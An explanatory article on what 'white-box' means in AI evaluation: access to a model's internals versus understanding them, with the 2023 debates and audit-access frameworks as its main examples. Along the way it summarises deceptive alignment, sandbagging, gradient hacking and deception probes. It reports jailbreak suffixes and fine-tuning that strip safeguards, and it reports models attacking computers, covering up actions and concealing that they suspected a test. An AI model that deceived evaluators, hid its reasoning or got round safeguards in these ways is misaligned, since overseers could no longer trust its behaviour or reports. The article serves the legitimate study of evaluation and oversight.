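# What "white-box evaluation" means: access to a model's internals or understanding of them

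## What black-box and white-box mean for a trained AI model

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Usually the evaluator runs the model on a set of inputs, scores the outputs, and infers how the model will act on other inputs. AI companies use the results to decide, for example, whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. Writers on the subject call an evaluation "black-box" if the evaluator works only with inputs and outputs, and "white-box" if the evaluator works with the model's internals in some way.

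The phrase "in some way" is ambiguous. A researcher who has a copy of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can print every number in it and every number it computes while answering a question. She may still be unable to say why it gave that answer. Anthropic, an AI company, writes in the introduction to its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where it publishes research on the insides of models, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The researcher's model is a white box if the term means that she can see its internals, but not if it means that she can explain them. People who write about AI use the term both ways, and both uses are older than AI evaluation.

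### One prompt through a network

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" as an example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Software first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Roughly, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The multipliers are the model's weights, also called parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same from prompt to prompt. The results from each layer are the activations, which differ with every prompt.

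Suppose one unit of such a network receives the numbers 3 and 4, has weights 2 and −1, and turns any negative total into zero. Its activation is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. A gradient is the rate at which one quantity changes as another changes. Raising the first input from 3 to 3.1 raises the activation by 0.2, so the gradient of the activation with respect to that input is 2. Raising the first weight from 2 to 2.1 raises the activation by 0.3, so the gradient with respect to that weight is 3. Software can compute gradients like these back through all the layers, and training uses them to repeatedly shift each weight a little in the direction that reduces the model's error. Weights, activations and gradients make up the model's internals.

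At the end of the stack the model produces one score for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores *z* into probabilities:

p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j), where the sum runs over all tokens *j*.

If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with scores of 5 for "Austin", 3 for "Houston" and 1 for "Dallas", the output probabilities would be about 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next. Someone chatting with the model sees only the chosen tokens. Some services also return the probabilities, so an evaluator can see how close the runner-up came, but not how the model arrived at either token's probability.

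Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer ("Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is…"). The model produces this text, called the chain of thought, token by token like any other output, though it can look like a view of the model's internals. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) classes reading the chain of thought as a black-box method. He also gives a reason not to rely on it too heavily, which is that Anthropic found that one of its newer models, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the reasoning.

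### Older uses of the terms

The mathematician Norbert Wiener defined "black box" and "white box" in a footnote to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (first published in 1948), his book on control and communication in animals and machines. He warned that their usage was "not very well determined", and this is still true. His black box is a circuit that performs a definite operation on an input voltage, though we may know nothing of the structure that performs it. His white box is a similar circuit whose builder fixed the relation between input and output in advance, according to "a definite structural plan". The builder of such a box can therefore both see it and explain it.

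Wiener wanted white boxes in order to imitate black ones. He proposed sending the same random noise into the black box and each of several white boxes, multiplying each white box's output by the black box's, and averaging the product over time. If the white boxes' outputs g₁, g₂ and so on are chosen so that they don't overlap mathematically, the averages give coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on, and the sum c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + … behaves like the black box. Wiener noted that the internal structure of this copy may be "vastly different" from the original's, so the engineer gets a readable model of the behavior but learns nothing certain about the mechanism. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes Black Box theory more simply, as dealing with systems that an observer can't fully observe directly.

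Software testers adopted the same two terms. In the official glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the *White Box Testing* entry describes a method that assumes "explicit and substantial knowledge of the internal structure" of the thing being tested. The *black box testing* entry describes a method that assumes no such knowledge. TechTarget's *What is white box testing?* adds understanding to the definition, describing the code structure as "known and understood by the tester". Knowing the structure and understanding it are separate conditions, but the distinction rarely matters for software.

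Security researchers who attack AI models care about the first condition. In a taxonomy of such attacks, NIST (2025) gives the white-box attacker full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, while the black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can only send queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters. A typical attack adds a faint disturbance to an image so that a classifier mislabels it while a person sees no difference. An attacker with the parameters can compute the gradient of the classifier's error *L* with respect to every pixel of the image *x*, and then take one small step of size ε:

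x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

An attacker with an image model's parameters can use the gradient to shift every pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the error. This doesn't require understanding what any given neuron does. Without the parameters, an attacker can still estimate a useful direction from queries alone, and NIST reports that recent techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

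Researchers in explainable AI, who try to make the decisions of AI models intelligible to people, mostly care about the second condition. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) lists linear regression, decision trees and rule-based systems as "white-box models", because a person can read them, and lists neural networks as black boxes. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) explains that each path from the root of a decision tree to a leaf gives a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, then this outcome". The survey calls a model a black box when people can't understand the reasoning behind it. Publishing the model's weights would not change that. "Gray-box" has a second meaning here too. In *Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare* (2023), it refers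 to a model that is moderately easy to explain, regardless of how much anyone knows about its parameters.

The field doesn't use these terms consistently, though. Das and Rad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define a white box as a model whose parameters and architecture are known, but warn that knowing them "alone won't make the model explainable". *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, likewise defines a black box by access, as a model we can query without having access to its architecture or weights.

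Other writers put both ideas into one definition. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Deep neural networks tend to be too complicated. Her main proprietary example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its owner keeps the formula secret, yet Rudin reports that a model with three readable rules about age and past crimes predicts just as accurately. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) gives a similar definition, in which the internals are either unknown to the observer or known but not understandable.

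If a model is a black box when it is either hidden or not understood, then it is a white box only when it is both open and understood. A language model with public weights is therefore a black box to Rudin and a white box to Das and Rad, even though they don't disagree about any facts.

### Why trained networks separate seeing from explaining

Suppose a shop's website contains a line of code that gives free shipping to orders over 50 dollars. A tester who reads the line knows to try an order of exactly 50 dollars, which an outsider might never think of. If a customer then complains about paying for shipping on a 50-dollar order, the same line explains the charge. Amodei gives the example of a delivery app that lets him leave a tip because a human specifically programmed it to. Code records what its programmers meant the program to do, so an engineer who can read the code has most of what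 they need to explain the program.

This isn't true of all software. A company that ships a program usually ships a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs, and someone can have every byte of it without being able to follow it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post by testingthewaters (2026), quotes a paper by Elhage and colleagues that compares their work on language models to turning "complicated binaries into human-readable source code". The comparison is a bit generous, because the binary was made from source code that someone wrote, and a trained model's weights were not.

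Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues that machine learning systems are opaque because their developers have limited influence on how the systems solve problems. He also sees this as an advantage, because training can find subtle solutions that a programmer would probably miss. Amodei borrows a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah, that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training method, but nobody designs the resulting mechanisms. Someone who looks inside finds matrices with billions of numbers and no comments explaining what they do.

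Researchers disagree about how wide the gap is today. They can explain some answers, such as the one to the Dallas question. Amodei describes a traced path in which a "Dallas" feature, meaning a pattern of activations that stands for a concept, activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". Researchers found more than 30 million such features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Two leading teams have since scaled back their aim of explaining models fully. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering, and Lindsey reported a comparable shift at Anthropic a year later. But the company Goodfire argued in 2026 that individual neurons are more interpretable than people had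 assumed. According to testingthewaters's summary, part of its evidence is that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests there may be less to explain than the number of activations implies, though testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the big labs knows whether the finding applies to their unpublished architectures.

### Access, understanding and the use of internals

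"White-box" has two main senses when applied to evaluations. In the access sense, it refers to which parts of the model the evaluator can observe or change. An evaluator who downloads a model's weights has white-box access, even if she only asks the model questions. Writers on AI audits have developed this sense in the most detail. They distinguish black-box, gray-box, white-box and "outside-the-box" access, the last of which covers things like documentation and training data.

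In the understanding sense, an evaluation is white-box if it explains why the model produces its outputs. An evaluator might show that the model reached "Austin" by way of "Texas", and that suppressing "Texas" makes the answer wrong. This explains that one answer but not the whole model. Understanding comes in degrees, so evaluators need to state exactly what theirs covers. It also depends on who is trying to understand the model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) allows that a model may be a "glass box" for its developers but not for the doctors or customers who rely on it.

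Whether the evaluator's method uses the internals is a separate criterion from both of these senses. A method meets it by taking weights, activations or gradients as input, whether or not anyone can explain them. For example, a probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, might learn to raise an alarm when a model is about to lie, even if nobody knows what those activations mean. Representation reading, which scores how strongly a concept is present in the activations, also meets the criterion. So does a tool that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, built to read out the concepts in a model's middle layers. It averages gradients over many positions in a text and discards groups of activations that give poor readings, which requires no theory of why they do. Lindsey uses "white-box" for this criterion when he writes of "white-box monitoring", by which he means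 techniques that inspect activations directly.

A method that uses internals requires someone to have access to them, but not necessarily the evaluator. For example, a company could run a probe on its own model and send an outside evaluator only the scores. Understanding a model doesn't always require access to its internals either. Suppose a secret model is a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a constant, and an outsider can choose the inputs freely and see the exact result. She sets all ten to zero to learn the constant, then sets each to 1 in turn to learn its weight. After eleven queries she knows the whole formula. No method this simple works for a language model, and an evaluator can have all of its weights and still be unable to explain how it works.

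## The 2023 arguments over seeing a network and understanding it

In March 2023 OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 with a report on its safety tests. In one test, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, examined whether the model could copy itself and keep running without human help. That month Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he liked such tests for finding out what a model can do but doubted that they could show what it would choose to do. He proposed that evaluators also test how well developers understand the models they have trained.

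### Testing the developer's understanding

Hubinger worried mainly about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and tests because this serves some other goal, and would behave differently given the chance. A capable model of this kind could fool an evaluator who only sends prompts and reads answers. Hubinger thought it might be easier to avoid training such a model than to catch one afterwards, because the developer would not have to outwit it. He also feared that passing an outside behavioral test would become the accepted meaning of "safe", leaving companies little reason to look for deception in any other way.

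Hubinger called his alternative an understanding-based evaluation. The developer would have to explain what kind of model training produced and why, and the evaluator would judge the explanation, so a company could fail even if it handed over all of its model's weights. Hubinger wanted the requirements to get stricter as models became more capable. He also wanted to keep behavioral tests, partly because they might reveal the first deceptive model, which researchers could then study at length. He expected the public to find the idea reasonable, since other industries don't normally deploy powerful systems they don't understand.

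Hubinger's second post on the subject, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), works out what an evaluator has to assume to believe a result. It separates capabilities evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test when it would try. Ordinary behavioral tests can serve either purpose, but only if the model isn't gaming them. Hubinger borrows an example from Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, in which a model behaves well until someone shows it the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but evaluators can't build a test that triggers the bad behavior because they can't find the factors.

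Evaluators can make a test harder to game by first training the model on the task. If a model pretends to know nothing about biological weapons, for example, evaluators can collect multiple-choice questions on the subject, train the model on a random half and test it on the rest. Training rewards correct answers, so the model should stop pretending. It could keep pretending if it managed to steer its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking, but Hubinger thought this so difficult that evaluators could probably trust such tests until models were well beyond human ability. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, is less reliable here because a model that never makes a successful attempt is never rewarded for one.

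These tests use gradients, and the evaluator needs either the model's weights or someone else to do the training, so they are white-box in the access sense. Hubinger still classes them as behavioral, because the evaluator scores outputs and learns nothing about how the model produces them. They also measure only capabilities, because once evaluators have trained a model to do something, they can no longer tell whether it would have done it unprompted. Hubinger's remaining hope for testing alignment in advanced models is understanding-based evaluation. He gives a key assumption for each of the other methods but puts "???" for this one.

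### What would count as proof

The question marks are there because nobody knew how a developer could prove that it understood a model. One candidate method was causal scrubbing, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Suppose a developer thinks a model answers "Austin" to the Dallas question because certain activations represent Texas, and that nothing else about those activations matters. A tester can replace them with the corresponding activations from a prompt about Houston, which is also in Texas. The explanation passes this test if the model still answers "Austin".

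Hubinger objected that this test only checks whether an explanation includes enough. If every part of the model mattered for everything under an explanation, no swaps would be allowed, so the model's answer would never change and the explanation would pass. One of Redwood's researchers replied that they were already using gradient descent to find explanations in a way that partly dealt with the problem.

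Discussion in the comments raised a more basic difficulty. Causal scrubbing gives an average score over a set of inputs, and a good average is weak evidence against rare failures. Suppose a model sabotages one request in a million. An explanation that leaves out the sabotage is still right about the other 999,999, and a test on 10,000 random requests has only about a 1% chance of including a sabotaged one. An evaluator who relies on that score is hardly better off than one who ran 10,000 behavioral tests. Hubinger wanted a guarantee for the worst case, which has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. He thought scrubbing over all the training data would help but wasn't sure it would be enough.

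*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) later added another reason for caution. It describes a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. If a researcher checks 10,000 neurons with a test that gives false alarms 1% of the time, about 100 will look meaningful even if none are. Méloux and colleagues report that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An evaluator who judged a developer's explanation by how sensible it sounded could therefore pass a developer who didn't understand the network. The paper proposes treating an explanation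 as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty, and testing it against specific rival explanations.

### Belrose's argument from access

In her September 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, which opposed a moratorium on AI research, Nora Belrose argued that neural networks are already white boxes because "we have full read-write access to their internals". Belrose was head of interpretability at EleutherAI, a research group. She contrasted networks with brains, where scanners pick up only coarse traces of activity and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the 86 billion neurons. Parents therefore have to shape children from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments, and children sometimes do the opposite of what they're told. A developer can instead compute how to change each weight of a network to get a desired result.

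The single unit from earlier, with inputs 3 and 4, weights 2 and −1 and an output of 2, is enough to show how. Suppose the developer wants 5, and measures the error as the square of the difference, which is (2 − 5)² = 9. Gradient descent changes each weight *w* by a small step η against the gradient of the error *L*:

w′ = w − η · ∂L/∂w

The developer can carry out this training step without knowing what the unit is for. The gradients are 2 × (2 − 5) × 3 = −18 for the first weight and 2 × (2 − 5) × 4 = −24 for the second. With η = 0.01, the weights become 2.18 and −0.76, the unit outputs 3.5, and the error falls from 9 to 2.25.

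Belrose called gradient descent "almost impossible to trick". She argued that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, training would almost surely weaken the plan, because gradient descent tends to find simple solutions and a secret plan doesn't help the model get good ratings from humans.

This is a strong claim, and access alone doesn't establish it. If the unit above receives 1 and 4 instead, its total is −2, so it outputs zero. A small change to either weight leaves the output at zero, so both gradients are zero too. A unit that stays at zero on every training input gets no correction from the error, whatever it would do on other inputs. Belrose's answer has to be that training rarely produces such hidden mechanisms. That may be true, but someone would have to find out by experiment or by looking inside the network.

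### The compiled program and the thermostat

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher interested in brain-like AI, commented to dispute another of Belrose's statements, that people can "analyze and manipulate computer programs however we want at essentially no cost". He wrote that someone walking past a dumpster could take a suitcase of money from it for free, but won't if they don't know it's there. He described a trained model as a program with a billion unlabeled parameters and no documentation, and pointed out that interpretability researchers spend months on single projects. Belrose replied that running gradient descent takes almost no resources and is probably enough for alignment. She called interpretability work like her own "icing on the cake".

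Byrnes then asked Belrose to imagine giving a software engineer a one-terabyte compiled program. The engineer could look at every bit and step through the program as it ran, but Byrnes predicted that most engineers would still say it was closer to a black box. Belrose answered that the program was a white box "in a minimal sense", but much harder to work with than a network. To change what the program does, the engineer would have to decompile it and study it at length, whereas a network with a trillion weights could be trained to behave differently.

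Byrnes thought this confused being able to change a thing with being able to see how it works. A sealed box with lots of knobs on the outside that alter what it does would still be a black box. He contrasted it with an old thermostat whose dial has broken. Inside, a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts bends as the room warms and flips a switch at one fixed temperature. Nobody can adjust the thermostat, but Byrnes could explain how it works in 30 seconds.

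The examples come apart like this:

| Example | Are the parts visible? | Can people change them? | Can people explain the behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | Mostly not | Only crudely | Only in part |
| Trained network | Yes | Yes, with gradients as a guide | Only in part |
| One-terabyte compiled program | Yes | Yes, but without gradients | Only after long study |
| Thermostat with a broken dial | Yes | No | Yes |
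| Sealed box with knobs | No | Only the settings on the outside | Not from the knobs alone |

The access sense covers the first two columns, and the understanding sense covers the third. The compiled program is a white box only in the access sense, as Belrose granted when she called it a minimal one. The thermostat is a white box in the understanding sense, and in the access sense only for looking inside. The sealed box closely resembles AI services that let customers train a model online without seeing its weights. Belrose's argument depends on the second column, helped by gradients, while Byrnes was asking about the third.

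Another commenter pointed out that a neuroscientist needs an expensive scanner before she can start to look at a brain, while someone studying a network doesn't need one to look inside it. They still have to work out what the numbers mean, which may be so hard that free access doesn't help much.

### Where the dispute ended

Belrose and another AI researcher, Quintin Pope, repeated the white-box argument in the essay "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes was by then tired of arguing about the terms. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) asked everyone to stop using both "black box" and "white box" and to say what they meant instead.

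He offered two statements that he hoped everyone could accept. The first was that if a language model outputs "apple" and someone asks why it didn't output "banana", a satisfying answer might take decades of work. By contrast, if a plane tends to pitch left in low air pressure, its designers can probably work out why fairly quickly. The second was that anyone who trains a language model can view all of its weights and activations and run gradient descent on it, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain.

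Belrose didn't dispute either statement, and in a related discussion she went further than the first. She wrote that no complete description of a language model would ever be intuitive, because it's too complex to fit in anyone's head. Researchers can interpret selected parts, as critics interpret a poem, and different interpretations suit different purposes. But she didn't think this mattered much for safety, since mechanistic interpretability had done little for alignment compared with training on human feedback. Byrnes concluded that they disagreed about what the words meant and about whether the lack of explanations was worrying. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, another response to the essay, takes a position between theirs. It counts having the weights as a reason for hope, but one that the slow pace of interpretability research undermines.

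"Decades" now looks too pessimistic for at least some outputs, since researchers have traced the main steps behind the answer to the Dallas question. But Byrnes was right that the words were causing confusion. Belrose defined "white box" when she first used it, and Byrnes later agreed that her argument was valid on that definition. A reader who skipped the definition could still easily think that researchers knew how networks work. Byrnes's proposal didn't catch on, and AI evaluators still use both terms.

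### Whether evidence from internals would convince anyone

A developer who understood a model well enough to see that it was misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers didn't intend, would still have to convince other people. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from the model's internals alone probably wouldn't convince them. For example, a probe for deception might raise the alarm more often when testers give the model a fake chance to escape. Or a tool trained to report what a model expects might predict that an action will have terrible consequences, when no human can see how, even after hearing an explanation. Withdrawing a model from the market costs a lot of money, and the people who decide would have to trust the tool over what they can see for themselves.

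The post acknowledges that internals can help in other ways. They might lead evaluators to an input on which the model does something plainly bad, which anyone could observe. Evaluators would have to be careful, since someone who searches hard enough might be able to make any model look misaligned. Internals might also help evaluators interpret a known incident. If a model has sabotaged some research, for example, internal evidence could support or weaken the view that it did so on purpose.

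One commenter replied that researchers who use interpretability already work this way, first understanding a mechanism and then using it to produce behavior. His example was an image classifier that labels a whale as a shark when someone adds a baseball to the picture. Someone who knows what the classifier looks for in a shark can predict this, and anyone else can check the prediction by pasting in the baseball. On this view, the objection applies much more to a bare alarm from a probe than to an explanation, because an explanation implies predictions about what the model will do. Understanding a model therefore has an advantage here over merely using its internals. Amodei is more hopeful about internals generally. He has argued that people can't find solid evidence of deception because they can't catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts.

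Hubinger's proposal avoids part of the problem by putting the burden of proof on the developer. An evaluator would only have to convince others that the developer had failed to explain the model, not that the model was misaligned. Redwood Research allows for a similar approach by suggesting that evidence from a model's internals could trigger commitments that companies had made beforehand. But the companies and their regulators would first have to agree on what counts as an adequate explanation, and nobody had managed to write a test for that.

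### The standard in late 2026

Developers are still a long way from what Hubinger asked for. In the December 2026 update on Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey explains that the team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months over a full account of how models work. Part of the reason is that Claude and other models have misbehaved in ways that call for investigation, including attacking real people's computers and trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. This misbehavior counts against the strongest form of Belrose's claim, because developers trained all of these models with gradient descent, but it doesn't refute her view that access makes networks easier to correct than brains.

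The investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and the team now has tools for studying this that it lacked in 2023. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The pair scores better the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used the tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods. A description can show what information an activation holds, but not how the model computed that information or what it will do with it on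 the next prompt.

That is a serious gap for an understanding-based standard. testingthewaters lists several original motives for interpretability research, including explaining problematic behavior and anticipating it before anyone encounters it in real use. Investigators who start from a known incident need an explanation, but Hubinger's worst-case guarantee requires anticipating the behavior. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move at Google DeepMind toward measuring progress on practical test tasks, which doesn't provide that ability either.

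*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a Goodfire essay that Cammarata presents as a working hypothesis, gives the most optimistic recent estimate. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata stresses that the new percentages depend on where the researchers set their thresholds, but the improvement is large. Even so, 2–4% leaves 20,000 to 40,000 of every million poles unexplained, and a developer who knew the job of every pole would still have to work out what they do together on inputs that nobody has tried.

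## The 2024 audit paper that defined white-box as full access

Soon after Byrnes asked people to stop saying "white box", 21 researchers gave the term a definition that writers on AI audits still use in 2026. Their paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024), sorted audits by how much of a system the auditor can access. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models had only been able to send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the help of a summary document from the developer.

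The group worried that this would become the permanent norm, partly because companies were lobbying for it. In 2021, for example, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways, such as auditing inputs and outputs, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

### The five kinds of access

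An auditor with black-box access can design inputs, send them to the system and analyze the outputs. She may not know which part of the system she is testing. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may have come from the model or from a separate filter that blocked the request before it reached the model.

Gray-box access adds limited access to the model's internals. The paper's examples are input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens), neuron activations and output probabilities. White-box access covers the whole system, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further), so an auditor can change the model as well as inspect it. The definition doesn't require the auditor to explain how the model works, so it uses "white-box" to mean access rather than understanding.

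Under what the paper calls "de facto white-box" access, the auditor can run any computation on the model but can't copy the weights. She might develop her test on a mock model, then submit the code for the developer to run on the real one. The results can still reveal the weights. If they show that a unit received an activation of 3 and that the activation multiplied by its weight is 6, she can divide to get the weight, and with enough such numbers she could rebuild the model. The developer could instead give auditors full access in a secure room on its own premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities in person, with more than 300 inspectors.

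Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how developers built and deployed the system, such as code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. It is a separate kind of access rather than a level above white-box, since an auditor could have all this information and no way to run the model. It can reveal things that the weights don't, such as the hateful and abusive material that researchers found when they searched widely used training datasets, which others had overlooked.

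Later writers have mostly kept these categories but moved some of the boundaries. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses the black-, white- and outside-the-box definitions almost unchanged. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts the chain of thought as gray-box information, though Lindsey treats reading it as a black-box method. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data in white-box access. So a reader who knows that "white-box" refers to access still may not know whether the auditor saw the training data.

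### Why the gray-box column rules out interpretability

Casper and colleagues include a table of the techniques that each kind of access allows. In condensed form, it looks like this:

| Technique | Black-box | Gray-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets, and attacks that need only queries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks guided by output probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
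| Attacks that use gradients or alter activations | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mechanistic interpretability | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copying the weights | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Checking the developer's methods, data and code | No | No | No | No | Yes |

According to the note under the table, many levels of gray-box access are possible, and the table highlights attacks based on sampling probabilities because they are a common example. The gray-box column therefore describes an auditor who gets output probabilities and nothing else from inside the model. Such an auditor knows that "Austin" had a probability of 86.7%, but has no activations in which to look for "Texas". This is why the column rules out interpretability research, even though the definitions allow gray-box access to include neuron activations, which should make at least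 some of that research possible.

Suppose a company instead sends the auditor the activations of one layer for every prompt. According to the text, she has gray-box access. She can look for patterns in that layer or train a probe on it, but she can't follow the computation through the other layers or change an activation to see whether the answer changes. For her, the right table entry would be "partly". The text also describes de facto white-box access as a very light form of gray-box access, and the table lists mechanistic interpretability as possible with that access. The table is therefore not good evidence that gray-box access rules out interpretability.

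Fine-tuning has a similar problem. When the paper came out, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an online service without showing them any weights or activations. These customers could use only one technique from the white-box rows, so no single column of the table describes them.

### Attacks and fine-tuning need no explanation

Casper and colleagues name stronger attacks, interpretability and fine-tuning as three main benefits of white-box access. Attacks and fine-tuning need access to the model but no understanding of it.

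An attack here means a search for inputs that make a system fail. Gradients are harder to use on text than on images, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. But a program can still use the gradient to pick promising replacement tokens, try them, and keep whatever works best. Zou and colleagues (2023), whom the paper cites, used this kind of search to find strings of text that stop a chatbot from refusing. They got Vicuna-7B, an open model, to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests. Some strings also worked on GPT-4, whose weights the researchers didn't have, though the success rate on Claude 2 was only about 2%.

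Many of these strings look like gibberish. The researchers didn't need a theory of why the strings worked, because the program only had to measure whether each change brought the model closer to complying. An auditor could run the same search and report a serious weakness without being able to explain it.

Qi and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on as few as 10 examples could remove its safeguards. OpenAI's computers calculated the gradients, and the researchers didn't see them. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should be able to fine-tune models to search for harmful abilities that safety training has hidden. Hubinger would class this kind of search as a behavioral test.

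Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the audit paper, later helped measure how much these techniques add in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used eight methods to make an open model, Llama 3 8B, forget hazardous biology. They then tried to restore the knowledge with 11 attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the activations or weights. The best of the eight methods cut the model's score on a multiple-choice test from 70% to 26%, roughly the score expected from guessing. The strongest prompt attack raised it only to 28%, while the strongest attack on the activations or weights raised it to 66%.

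An auditor with black-box access would probably have concluded that this model no longer knew the material. Che and colleagues found that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning could undo even the leading forgetting methods. They also found that models vulnerable to tampering tended to be vulnerable to prompt attacks. Since nobody can try every prompt, tampering can help to test even models whose weights will stay secret. But it doesn't show the auditor where the model stored the knowledge or how the forgetting method hid it.

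### What interpretability adds

Casper and colleagues discuss understanding mainly in connection with interpretability. They point out that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but generally can't show that there are none. If auditors understood a model's computations well enough, they could predict its behavior on whole classes of inputs, including untested ones. This is close to what Hubinger wanted, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed understanding of state-of-the-art models was not yet possible.

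Much of what the paper lists under interpretability requires access to a model's internals but not an understanding of them. For example, an auditor might want to test for political sycophancy, meaning that the model panders to users by treating conservatives and liberals differently. She could train a classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the paper says, this is stronger evidence against political sycophancy than any number of inoffensive replies. That seems right if the classifier is good, but it may fail because it is too simple or uses activations from the wrong layer. Whether or not it succeeds, the classifier doesn't explain how the model produces its replies.

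The same is true of a result that the paper cites as evidence that networks represent truth. Burns and colleagues (2022) gave models yes-or-no questions with each answer filled in, and trained a probe on the activations. The probe assigned each version a probability of being true, p₁ for "yes" and p₂ for "no", and training minimized:

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is near zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 gets a loss of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 gets 0.25. The probe had no labels showing which answers were correct, but across six models and ten sets of questions, it was still 4% more accurate on average than the models' own answers. The result was surprising, but it didn't explain how the models arrived at whatever the probe had found.

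Newer probes do very well on the kind of lie they were trained on, but much worse on new kinds. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to tell whether four open language models were lying. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing gives 0.5. With full access and all the training data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. For one new kind, results were worse with access to hidden layers than with access to output probabilities alone. The researchers think the probes may have learned details specific to the training lies, such as traces of the instruction to deceive. Someone who could explain what a probe had learned might have predicted the poor results on new kinds of lie.

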